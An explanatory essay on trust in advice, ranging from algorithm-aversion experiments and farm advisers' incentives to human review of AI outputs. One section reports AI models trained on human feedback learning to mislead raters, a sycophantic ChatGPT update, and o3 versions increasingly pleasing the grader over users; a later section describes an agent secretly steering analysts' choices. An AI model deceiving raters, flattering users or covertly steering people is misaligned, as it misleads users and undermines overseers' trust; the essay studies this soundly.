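Growers can learn from experience fairly quickly that a tool is useless, but they need a very long time to learn which of two good tools is better. A grower who has used Yield Prophet for two years can't tell how accurate it is from her own results alone.

Extra fields give her less information than extra seasons would, because the same drought affects all of them. If she has three fields and the correlation between their results is 0.5, each season gives her the equivalent of 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent outcomes, so she still needs about 55 years to collect 83. Forecasts of a quantity, such as tonnes per hectare, give more information per season than right-or-wrong advice does, because she can see how far off each one was. An office reviewer who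 handles 20 cases a day would collect 83 outcomes within a week, but only if someone reported how each case turned out.

The same arithmetic shows why errors should affect trust more than successes do. Each right recommendation multiplies the odds that the tool is right 90% of the time rather than 80% by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, while each wrong one multiplies them by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. It takes about six right recommendations to make up for one wrong one, so a person who reacts strongly to an error isn't necessarily unreasonable.

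### Choosing a forecaster after seeing its errors

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people overreact to a machine's errors. It reports five experiments with 2,367 people in total. In three of them, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done from their application data. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next predictions or on a person's, usually their own.

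In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to groups that saw different results. *Algorithm Aversion* reports a significant effect in all four. *Reproducing the original findings* reanalyzes the data from the largest experiment and gives the counts for the airline task.

| Results seen before choosing | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 of 267 | 54% |
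| Their own | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Participants' own predictions had nearly twice the model's average error. They would have earned 49 cents on average by relying on the model and 30 cents by relying on themselves. Yet seeing the model's results made people less likely to choose it, while seeing their own results made no significant difference.

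In this experiment, 43% of those who had seen the model's results chose it, compared with 57% of those who had not. Those who had seen the results had seen ten predictions, or 15 in the student task, where the predictions missed by about 23 percentile points on average, so it would be an exaggeration to say that people abandon an algorithm after one mistake.

Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. In the largest experiment, even these people were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen its results. In the smaller airline experiment, that difference was not statistically significant.

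Part of the fall in confidence in the model was a reasonable correction. In the largest experiment, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked only 6 perfectly. Those who had seen the model's results expected 15. Seeing their own results also halved the number of states participants expected to rank perfectly themselves, from about 17 to 8. But their confidence in their own predictions barely changed, unlike their confidence in the model, and they were no less willing to bet on their own predictions.

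*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a 2017 experiment by Prahl and Van Swol, which also found that people relied less on an algorithm after it made an error. The paper suggests that people may expect too much of algorithms at first and doubt that algorithms learn from mistakes. Some evidence supports the second idea. In *Watch Me Improve* (2021), Berger, Adam and colleagues found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know, but differently on those they had seen err. Showing people that an adviser could learn was enough to offset the effect of having seen its errors. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (2025), a study of 905 participants, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues found that the preference for humans over AI shrank when both showed improvement.

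Dietvorst and colleagues also gave people an all-or-nothing choice. Follow-up work summarised in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* found that significantly more people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

Trust can also recover if people keep seeing the advice. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, asked 87 people to predict a river's level ten times and build flood defences to match. Each person saw a forecast, which the researchers attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, and learned the true level after every round. The first forecast was so bad that following it cost participants 30% of their starting money, but the other nine were good. The error did not reduce people's use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the expert's, and over the later rounds their use of the algorithm's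 advice grew more.

With only 42 people in one group and 45 in the other, the experiment could have missed a moderate aversion right after the error. Participants also saw the forecaster's average error over the previous 34 periods, which gave them a reason to treat the bad forecast as unusual. Most importantly, they kept seeing forecasts and results whether or not they used the advice. Dietvorst's participants made one choice and got no further feedback before it took effect. A grower who cancels her subscription after a bad year is in much the same position, because she won't see the later forecasts that might have changed her mind.

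### Forty heart sounds

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial that tested whether doctors would notice when a reliable system stopped working. The researchers recruited 48 physicians, counting 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in tests, but had edited its recommendations so that they got worse in each block of ten sounds. Each block contained five abnormal sounds.

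| Block | AI right | False alarms | Missed abnormal sounds | Physicians right, using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 | Above 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 | Above 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 58.3% |

In the first block, the physicians would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the others, they corrected some of the AI's errors but did worse than physicians working unaided. Schlicker and colleagues measured unaided performance by randomly choosing half of the participants to classify each sound before seeing the recommendation. The accuracy of these first answers didn't change significantly from block to block.

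Answering first didn't protect people from the AI's mistakes. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, those who answered first were right 52.1% of the time after seeing the AI's recommendation, barely above chance, compared with 64.6% for those who saw it from the start. Anyone who switched to agree with the AI in that block gave up a correct answer.

Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline: 8 of the 24 who answered first and 10 of the other 24. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although its accuracy had fallen from 90% to zero.

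The last block also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so the trial can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of the wrong recommendations. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the results. Real failures may be slower and harder to spot, and doctors at work have less time, though they know more about the patient.

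### Visible errors and hidden ones

Dietvorst's participants saw the correct answer beside each of the model's predictions. The published procedure for the heart-sound trial includes no step where the physicians learned the correct answer, so they could detect an AI error only by disagreeing with the AI and trusting their own judgment.

Disagreement is a much weaker signal of the AI's accuracy than seeing the correct answers. Suppose a physician working alone is right 75% of the time, and the physician's errors are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree on average on 3 sounds in 10 when the AI is 90% accurate, 4.5 when it is 60% accurate, and 5 when it is 50% accurate. Chance could easily produce differences that small in blocks of ten. Had the physicians seen the correct answers, they would have known that the AI made four errors in the second block. A system that was 96% accurate would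 make four or more errors in fewer than one block in 2,000.

Even in the last block, when this physician would disagree with the AI about 7.5 times in 10, either of them could be wrong each time. The physicians seem to have blamed themselves. Among those who answered first, confidence in their own first answers fell across the blocks, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the reported 96% accuracy led the physicians to doubt their own judgement rather than the system. Dietvorst's participants, by contrast, had no accuracy figure to compare with the errors they saw and knew only that thoughtful analysts had built the model.

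Counting how many sounds the AI called abnormal would not have revealed the failure either. Each block had 5 abnormal sounds, and the AI reported 6, 7, 6 and then 5. Its count was correct only in the fourth block, where every answer was wrong. Schlicker and colleagues propose that hospitals and developers use monitoring tools to detect shifts in how common a condition appears to be. Such a tool would have missed this failure unless it also checked some answers against a reliable diagnosis.

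In a clinic, doctors would sometimes learn only later whether the AI was right. A scan might show that the AI had wrongly called a heart abnormal, but a patient whose murmur it missed might go home without a scan, and the doctor might never hear of the error. Doctors would learn of the system's false alarms more often than its missed diagnoses, even if the missed diagnoses did more harm.

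## Farm advisers, their relationships and their interests

A grower who sees too few harvests to judge a forecast can ask an agronomist, a specialist in crops and soils who sees results on many farms. The agronomist's extra evidence is limited because nearby farms share the same weather. If an agronomist has 30 clients and the correlation between their results is 0.5, each season provides the equivalent of 30/(1 + 29 × 0.5), or about two, independent outcomes. At that rate, it would take 43 years to collect the 83 outcomes needed to distinguish a tool that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. If the farms were far enough apart that the correlation was only 0.1, each season would provide nearly eight independent outcomes, and it would take 11 years.

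Farmers use advisers much more than software. According to a figure cited in *Agronomist–farmer knowledge encounters* (Ingram, 2008), 96% of UK farmers used an adviser in 2002. In the 2016 survey by Rose and colleagues, only 28% of farmers named software among the tools they found most useful. The two surveys asked different questions, but the gap is large.

### What an adviser supplies

An adviser does much of the work that a program leaves to the farmer. In California, licensed pest control advisers walk the fields, identify pests, estimate their numbers and recommend treatments, as Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer (2025) explain in *Conflicts of interest, risk aversion, and pesticide use in California agriculture*. The farmer doesn't have to enter data or relearn a program each spring.

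Farmers can also ask an adviser to explain a recommendation, and hearing the reasons may make them discount it less. Gardezi, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in farming*, worried that farmers who got recommendations on a phone would have little or no chance to ask questions about them. Today's chatbots answer follow-up questions, so advisers have less of an advantage here. But a chatbot, like a person, can give a fluent reason that had nothing to do with how it reached the recommendation.

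Advisers also learn about the field from the conversation. One agronomist whom Ingram interviewed liked to ask farmers what would happen if they ploughed across a slope, which reduces erosion, instead of telling them to do it. If a farmer explained why that was impossible on that field, the agronomist dropped the suggestion. This let them check general advice about erosion against the conditions of a particular field before anyone acted on it. FARMSCAPE's scientists did something similar when they ran a simulator for groups of growers.

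Such conversations work better when the two people already know each other. A report for the Office for Environmental Protection, an environmental watchdog, found that English farm advisers stressed trust, long-term engagement and local relevance. Advisers have an interest in saying so, and only 16 farmers and land managers gave feedback to check the findings.

Finally, an adviser has a reputation to lose. Advisers told Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer that anyone who failed to control pests at a reasonable cost would lose clients and struggle to find new ones. A farmer who can't assess the advice may still reason that an adviser whose advice was usually bad would have gone out of business. This reasoning is sensible as long as clients notice the consequences of bad advice.

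### Deference, conflict and partnership

Conversations between advisers and farmers aren't always friendly. Ingram interviewed 31 agronomists and 17 farmers in England about how they made decisions together, and sorted their accounts into four kinds of encounter. In the first, the agronomist decides and the farmer defers. One agronomist said, "I never withdraw a recommendation," and a farmer said of his agronomist, "I leave it to him."

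In the second, they disagree and the farmer changes or rejects the advice. One agronomist prepared a detailed nutrient plan for a farm. The farmer found it too complicated and told him, "I just mixed it all together and divided it by the area." The agronomist ended the relationship. Other agronomists blamed such changes on farmers' incompetence, while farmers said the advice didn't fit how they worked.

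In the third, the farmer dictates what advice he wants and the agronomist provides it. Farmers spoke of sacking agronomists, and one had hired two at once to compare them. In the fourth, the two work as partners. If the farmer suggested a fertiliser rate 20–30 kg higher than the agronomist recommended, they might settle on a rate in between. The formula for the best weight of advice supports this compromise if the farmer and agronomist are about equally accurate and don't make the same mistakes.

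Ingram did not pair farmers with their own agronomists, partly because the agronomists wanted to protect their clients' confidentiality. An outbreak of foot and mouth disease also prevented her from watching farmers and agronomists together. All the farmers had taken part in schemes promoting better care of soil and water, so they were probably more interested in advice than most farmers. The interviews are good evidence that all four kinds of encounter occur, but they can't show how common each one is.

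Farmers who defer to an adviser can trust the wrong person, or trust a good adviser on a question where the advice is poor. An agronomist who worked for a distributor described "screaming at" maize growers to sow by 10 May, "whether the soils are capable or not", though working soil before it is ready can damage its structure. A farmer who left everything to this agronomist would be over-relying on a person, as a clerk over-relies on a score. The agronomist's other clients would get the same deadline, so one adviser's mistake could affect a whole district.

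The third kind of encounter has the opposite problem. One farmer sacked an independent agronomist who disliked reduced tillage, which means ploughing less, and wouldn't support it. The farmer may have been right, since reduced tillage can prevent erosion. But a farmer who keeps only the advisers who agree with him loses a second opinion. Another independent agronomist said soil erosion would almost have to "stand out like a sore thumb" before agronomists mentioned it.

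Advisers therefore have a reputational reason to avoid failures that clients can see. An adviser loses clients over a field full of aphids, but may not lose them over gradual soil erosion or an unnecessary spray. Advisers can keep clients by giving good advice or welcome advice, and clients who can't tell the difference will reward either.

### Whether farmers trust advisers who sell

Many farm advisers work for companies that sell agricultural chemicals. The English evidence is mixed on whether farmers trust them less than public or independent advisers. For *Considering the source* (2013), Sutherland, Mills and colleagues did qualitative fieldwork with farmers, advisers and promoters in four environmental advice schemes. They concluded that a service's expertise and how long it had existed mattered more for trust than whether it was public, private or charitable.

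They also found that farmers trusted services they saw as impartial or as actively on the side of farming. A farmer who prefers an adviser on the side of farming, rather than an impartial one, may get advice that suits the farm at the public's expense. Sutherland and colleagues warn that advisers may have an incentive to show farmers the easiest way to get an environmental grant instead of the action that would most help the environment.

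Chivers and Collins (2022), in *(Un)willingness to contribute financially towards advice surrounding diffuse water pollution*, draw a more negative conclusion from the same study: farmers distrusted commercial advisers because many had a "hidden agenda". Both accounts could be right. A farmer might distrust agrochemical companies but trust an agronomist from one of them who has visited for 15 years. Ingram found that farmers often stayed with an agronomist who changed employers, which suggests that they are loyal to the person.

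Farmers don't automatically trust public advisers more, either. Research described in *Using word clouds to present farmers’ perceptions of advisory services* puts agronomists, accountants and vets in an "inner ring" that farmers are likely to listen to, because these advisers concentrate on improving the business. Government staff and charities are in the outer ring, because farmers think their advice may restrict what the farm can do. But none of this research shows whether the trusted advisers give better advice.

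### Advisers who sell what they recommend

Wuepper, Roleff and Finger compared the choices of Swiss growers who got information from different sources. Agrarforschung Schweiz's *Public and Private Extension Influence Pest-Control Strategies* summarises their study of 733 non-organic farms growing cherries, plums, berries or wine grapes. In surveys between 2016 and 2018, the growers reported how they dealt with the spotted-wing drosophila, a fruit fly new to the country, and where they got their information, and they could give more than one source.

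Growers who used public sources were 9–10% more likely to take preventive measures such as nets. Those who got information from companies that sell plant-protection products were 8–9% more likely to use synthetic insecticides. Nobody yet knew much about what worked against the fly, and no single measure was fully effective. The growers therefore had little experience of their own to check the advice against.

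Growers who already prefer spraying may choose to consult sellers, so a higher rate of spraying among sellers' clients does not by itself show that sellers persuaded them. Suppose 80% of growers who prefer spraying use insecticide and 40% of the others do, regardless of the advice they get. If growers who prefer spraying make up 60% of the sellers' clients and 40% of the public service's, then 64% of the sellers' clients will spray, compared with 56% of the public service's, even though no adviser influenced anyone.

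The researchers controlled for many differences between the farms, including size and specialisation, and their tests suggested that unmeasured differences were unlikely to explain the results. However, a grower's preference for spraying is harder to measure than farm size. The study also counted growers as using public sources only if they had made some effort, such as attending an event or subscribing to a newsletter, and those growers may also be more willing to put up nets.

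Even if the difference is entirely due to influence, that influence might come from public advisers rather than sellers, since public advisers may promote nets to reduce insecticide use. Comparing the two groups shows how much they differ, but not which one departs from what growers would have done without advice.

Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer studied the question on a much larger scale. California records pesticide applications on its farms, and its permit system often names the farm's advisers. The researchers linked these records for about 592,000 crop-years from 2012 to 2021, where a crop-year is one crop in one field in one calendar year. They looked up each adviser's employer and sorted the advisers into four groups.

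| Adviser | Source of income | What the adviser could lose in a pest outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Salary and commission from a chemical retailer | Clients |
| Independent | Fee per hectare from each client | Clients |
| Farm staff | Salary from one farm | The job |
| Farmer with a licence | The crop | Part of the crop |

After allowing for crop, county, year, organic farming and the size of the field and farm, the researchers found that clients of sales advisers used slightly less pesticide than clients of independents. They also used a smaller share of the newer products still under patent, which usually cost more. If commissions encouraged overselling, these clients should have used more of everything the retailer sells.

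The researchers compared the two groups on each of ten major crops, using three measures of pesticide use. Clients of independent advisers used more in 11 of the 30 comparisons and clients of sales advisers in 3, with no clear difference in the other 16. An earlier Californian study, from the 1970s, found that farmers with sales advisers spent twice as much on pesticides, although the gap seemed to be closing. Two surveys there in the 2000s found no significant difference.

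Sales advisers' clients did use more adjuvants, substances that help a spray spread or stick. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Drivers of Agricultural Pesticide Use in California* reports an 8.4% increase in the number of adjuvants per application, but no increase in the total amount applied. People in the trade told the researchers that commissions depend on profit, and that adjuvants have much larger profit margins than pesticides. Commissions may therefore influence advice when they are large enough.

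Selection can't easily explain the main result. Surveys suggest that Californian farmers who rely heavily on pesticides are more likely to have sales advisers, which should have made those advisers look worse. But farmers with difficult pest problems might be more willing to pay for an independent adviser, which would make independents look worse. Independents may also recommend more pesticide out of caution, because they may lack the liability insurance that retailers provide. If commissions raised pesticide use by 5% and the independents' caution raised it by 6%, sales advisers' clients would still use about 1% less than independents' clients.

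Farm-staff advisers were associated with the heaviest pesticide use against insects and diseases, but not against weeds. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer suggest that fear explains this, since insects and diseases can get out of control quickly and weeds rarely do. An adviser with one employer could lose all their work if blamed for a ruined crop. The researchers had not predicted which group would be most cautious, so they treat this explanation as tentative. They also had no data on yields, so the extra spraying could have been worthwhile.

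The Swiss and Californian results are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes and compared different advisers. The Swiss study looked at whether growers used any insecticide against one unfamiliar pest, and compared sellers with a public service. The Californian study measured farmers' total pesticide use, and its closest comparison was between two kinds of private adviser who both depend on keeping clients. Sellers could have more influence when a pest is new and farmers can't check the advice against their own experience.

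### Separating advice from sales

When California introduced licences for pest control advisers in 1971, legislators proposed a law to separate advice from pesticide sales. It failed, and sales advisers are still the largest group of advisers in the state. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer think that policy should now focus on reducing the fear of outbreaks, perhaps through crop insurance. Their results weaken the case for separation in California, but the advisers they compared work in a system where farmers know about the commissions and can reject a recommendation. Overselling might be easier where farmers have less choice of adviser.

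Separation would also take away advice that farmers now get without paying a fee. *Factors associated with farmers' use of fee-for-service advisors* (2021) notes a concern that farmers who can't afford an adviser use "free" advice from their suppliers instead. In England, Chivers and Collins asked farmers and advisers about charging for the government's free advice on water pollution. About 63% of the 330 participants responded negatively, and only 10% were clearly willing to pay. Farmers may be more willing to pay for advice that protects their own crops than a river, so these figures probably overstate their resistance to paying an agronomist.

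Studying agronomists who change employers would better separate selection from influence. When an agronomist leaves a chemical company to work independently and the clients follow, the farmers, fields and adviser stay the same, but the source of the adviser's income changes. If spraying then fell on those farms but not on similar ones, selection would be an unlikely explanation. The researchers did not attempt this analysis in California because farmers there rarely switched between types of adviser and the permit records were too imprecise to date the switches.

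### AI models trained to win approval

An AI model can have a similar problem to an adviser who depends on pleasing clients. Developers train many models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then adjusts the first model so that the second model scores its answers higher. This rewards correct answers only as far as people can recognise that they are correct.

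Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and raters approve 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Training could raise the approval rate by making more answers right or by making the wrong ones more persuasive.

| Model | Answers that are right | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 66% | 82% |
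| Becomes more accurate | 80% | 30% | 78% | 92% |
| Becomes more convincing | 60% | 60% | 78% | 69% |

Raters gave the last two models the same approval, but someone who relies on approved answers would be wrong 8% of the time with one and 31% with the other.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge answers that a model produced before and after it was trained on human feedback. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 points on programming tasks.

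Those models are old, but the problem has since appeared in a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot flattering and too quick to agree with users. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had probably weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check.

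*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), by Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines whether models learn to aim at the reward itself. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what they had been taught the grader wanted. This growing tendency to please the grader is different from deceiving a human rater, although it could lead to that if the rater is easy to fool.

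Farm advisers are an imperfect comparison for AI models because farmers judge an adviser partly by the harvest, months after the advice, while a rater usually judges a model's answer right after reading it. An adviser whose confident recommendations ruin crops will eventually lose clients, but a model trained only on immediate ratings isn't corrected when its advice later turns out to be bad.

An adviser can also resist a commission. The Californian advisers had a financial reason to oversell pesticides but apparently didn't, whether from honesty, small margins or fear for their reputation. Unlike a commission, training changes the model itself towards whatever gets more reward, even if the model has no wish to sell anything, so the Californian results don't justify expecting a model to resist a bad reward.

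Farmers know that a sales adviser earns commission and can allow for it, but chatbot users seldom know what the chatbot's raters liked. However, developers can change what a model is rewarded for much more easily than a legislature can change how advisers are paid. For example, they can reward a model for writing code that passes tests instead of code that impresses a reader. Farm advice is harder to score because the result may take a season to appear and depends on the weather.

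### What crop advisers want from AI tools

Farmers may get much of their AI advice through the advisers they already have. In August 2023 a team led by the sociologist Maaz Gardezi surveyed certified crop advisers across North America. Joosse (2024), in *Building Trust in AI Farming Tools*, reports that 59.6% expected AI to affect their work within a few years and that about half were very optimistic about what it could do for yields and the environment. Gardezi thought farmers would not adopt the new tools directly, because they would need someone to explain how the models worked.

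The same article describes a survey of 312 maize and soybean farmers in South Dakota that suggests why farmers might want help. About 70% were mostly worried about the cost of decision support tools, the security of their data and the knowledge needed to use the tools, and somewhat worried about whether the recommendations were reliable. Another 22% were highly concerned about all four. An adviser who uses one tool for many clients can spread the cost and the effort of learning it across them, but can't remove the worry about who owns the data.

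Gardezi's team later asked more than 2,000 crop advisers to take part in a discrete-choice experiment, in which people choose between imaginary products with different features and researchers work out from their choices how much each feature matters. The tools varied in cost, accuracy, how finely they divided up a field, how much data they required and who owned the data. An adviser might choose between a very accurate tool that needs extensive measurements on the farm and a less accurate one that uses satellite images.

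According to the University of Vermont, where several of the researchers work, advisers tended to choose the tool that was easier to use. Cost and control of the data were among the strongest influences on their choices, and they much preferred tools that gave users full or shared control to ones that gave a company exclusive ownership. Advisers who were optimistic about AI were more willing to enter a lot of data. The university's account gives no figures for these preferences, so it doesn't show how much accuracy advisers would give up to save an hour of data entry.

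Farmers seem to have similar priorities. In Midwestern US focus groups described in the thesis *Factors influencing the adoption of AI-based technology in agriculture*, their top priorities for a pest-detection app were ease of use, data ownership and higher returns per acre. Ease of use also mattered with older farm tools, which farmers often abandoned because of the effort they took.

Choosing the less accurate tool can be reasonable, since an accurate program that needs 40 soil samples is useless to an adviser who has time to take five. But these choices were between hypothetical tools, and people who say they would accept an annual fee or an hour of typing may not do so in practice.

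The advisers also wanted to be able to edit recommendations, adjust a tool to local conditions and check its results in the field. Editing makes the adviser a reviewer, so it improves the advice only if the adviser corrects more errors than they introduce. The experiment measured advisers' preferences, not the quality of their edits. Advisers also stand to benefit from editable tools, because a tool that needs an expert to edit it is unlikely to replace the expert. They may still be right, but their preference is weak evidence that farmers would get better advice from an editable tool.

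### AI advice services for farmers

Some new services answer farmers' questions directly. *AgroAskAI* (2025) describes a system in which several AI agents work together to answer questions about adapting a farm to the climate. The developers wrote questions that farmers in particular regions might ask, then compared the system's answers with those of ChatGPT and of CROPWAT, an older program that calculates how much water crops need. Sixteen of AgroAskAI's answers named specific projects or institutions that could help the farmer, compared with four of ChatGPT's. AgroAskAI also recommended drought-resistant livestock breeds, which ChatGPT often left out.

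CROPWAT couldn't help with livestock, but nobody designed it to. The comparison with ChatGPT is fairer, though it mostly shows that the new system's answers covered more. An answer that covers more can still name a real support scheme for which the farmer doesn't qualify, or recommend a breed that nobody sells nearby. People may also find a longer, more specific answer convincing whether or not it is right. Gardezi and colleagues report a growing concern in the industry that farmers overrate the scientific validity of AI recommendations, and a service that answers farmers directly has no adviser to correct them.

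Other services put a person between the AI system and the farmer. In *Pezego-HITL*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for Ghana, where public extension officers have far more farmers to advise than they can visit. A language model drafts advice on a pest problem using a database of approved pesticides. A second step checks the draft for banned products, unsafe doses and treatments that don't suit the crop's stage of growth. A local officer then approves or corrects the draft before the farmer sees it.

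The developers tested the system on 1,240 simulated cases. It followed every safety rule in 94% of them, and its advice met 95% of the criteria for usefulness on average. Another language model marked the results, and its agreement with human experts had a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good, but the marker could still share some of the system's mistakes. The developers also surveyed 30 officers and 36 farmers, who had used the system at workshops, on topics including trust and whether they thought it protected their yields. Neither the simulated tests nor the survey compared farmers' actual harvests with and without the service.

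If 6% of the answers break a safety rule, an officer who rejects advice on a vague suspicion could easily throw out more good answers than bad. Looking up a pesticide in the official register is a much better check, because it can settle whether the product is legal. It is harder to judge whether the treatment suits a particular field, and the officer's local knowledge matters more for that.

But officers don't check every answer afresh. To save time, the system stores advice that they have approved and sends it straight to later farmers with similar problems. In the tests it reused stored advice in 59.6% of cases, which helped to cut the time within which it delivered 95% of its answers from 28.6 seconds to 12.9. The crop, the pest and the stage of growth must match exactly. The system then calculates

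similarity = 0.6 × match in location + 0.4 × match in the description of the damage,

and reuses the advice if the result is at least 0.83. When the locations match perfectly, the descriptions need to score only (0.83 − 0.6)/0.4, or about 0.58. Two farmers in the same place could therefore describe rather different damage and get the same recommendation.

An officer who approves a draft may thus be deciding for many farmers at once, including some whose fields the officer has never heard about. Good advice reaches them all within seconds, but if the officer misses an error, the system can repeat it, marked as expert-approved, to every farmer whose case is similar enough.

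## Why reviewers approve recommendations that are wrong

The officer in Ghana who lets a bad draft through may know the crop well and want the farmer to succeed. Approving everything is even the best choice for a reviewer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. But reviewers also approve errors they would have caught working alone.

### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to shift one's judgement towards a number or answer one has already seen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can have this effect. Automation bias is following a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead a person to accept a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

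Anchoring and trust in machines are hard to separate when a reviewer sees an AI system's answer, because the answer is both an anchor and a machine's output. Anchoring may have been the larger influence on the Greek teachers who corrected harsh marks, since the AI label accounted for only a small part of the error.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested both biases on 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. The table shows how many percentage points their estimates were from the true figure, on average.

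| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The experts did better with the AI, although its estimates were very accurate for only about half of the images. Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the experts always did the AI round second.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that laboratories need for one common kind of DNA sequencing. If a pathologist overestimates the share, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and wrongly report that it found no mutation. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI, or 7%, an expert moved from the correct side of 25% to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29 others, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one to agree with the AI. Experts who switched sides to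 agree with the AI were therefore more often wrong than right, even though experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they used it.

Rosbach and colleagues say their 7% agrees with earlier medical studies, which found rates of 6% to 11%. But the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right and so couldn't mislead anyone. If the AI was on the wrong side of the cutoff for a quarter of the images, and the experts had first judged three-quarters of those correctly, there would be 105 correct answers that the AI could have led them to overturn. The 38 reversals would be 36% of those.

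But some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, and an expert who said 24% one week could easily say 27% two weeks later. A comparison group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how often this happens.

Experts could reach a wrong answer without blindly accepting the AI's estimate. In the researchers' statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first estimate 0.55. Suppose an expert's own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%. If she moves 44% of the way toward the AI's estimate, she arrives at 28.8%. She has changed a right answer to a wrong one, even though she treated the AI as slightly less reliable than herself.

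A weight near one half is also close to the best weight for an equally accurate adviser, so it isn't evidence of bias by itself. A further analysis provides stronger evidence. The experts gave the AI's estimates less weight when these were poor, so they had partly recognised the bad advice, but they still moved towards it.

Reviewers can defer to a wrong recommendation even after forming a judgement of their own to anchor them. In the heart-sound trial, physicians who had already answered still gave up correct answers to agree with a failing system.

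### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

Anchoring on a number is easy to measure because the number is on the screen. But a reviewer working with an AI agent (a system that can take actions such as running code) may encounter its preferences in dozens of small suggestions before there is any result to review. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand over their work still make the decisions that matter.

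In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, the paper behind that page, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 specialists in working out causes from data. Each used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. The work took about an hour, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

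The analysts had to make four choices on the way to the recommendation, and each had two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare farms by their levels of output or by how much these changed;
- whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme;
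- whether to weight farms by their production or count each one equally.

For every participant, the researchers tossed a coin for each choice, and again for the final recommendation, to decide which option the agent would favour. They gave the agent hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without misrepresenting the data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants didn't know about the coin tosses.

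The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would have agreed with it half the time by chance. If the coin toss decided a share *f* of the choices, and the analysts agreed by chance on half of the rest, then *f* + (1 − *f*)/2 = 0.86, so the coin toss decided 72% of the choices. Analysts who had already taken a side were also 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent argued against them than when it agreed.

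The agent's preference about the final recommendation had no statistically significant effect. But its preferences in the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis, which Herdagdelen and colleagues describe as exploratory, suggests that a careful reviewer could resist an agent's conclusion and still reach it by accepting the choices that lead there.

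Neither option was wrong, so this was not over-reliance in the usual sense. The analysts might have resisted more if the agent had argued for a bad method, and they had little reason to spend time defending one acceptable option against another. Still, the experiment shows that an agent with a consistent leaning could push many analyses in the same direction without making any single choice that a checker could call an error.

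The analysts' explanations would not have helped a checker much. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They weren't necessarily hiding its influence, because people asked to justify a statistical method usually give reasons for it without saying where they first heard them. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and people who have been persuaded of something may often feel this way.

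### Errors too rare to look for

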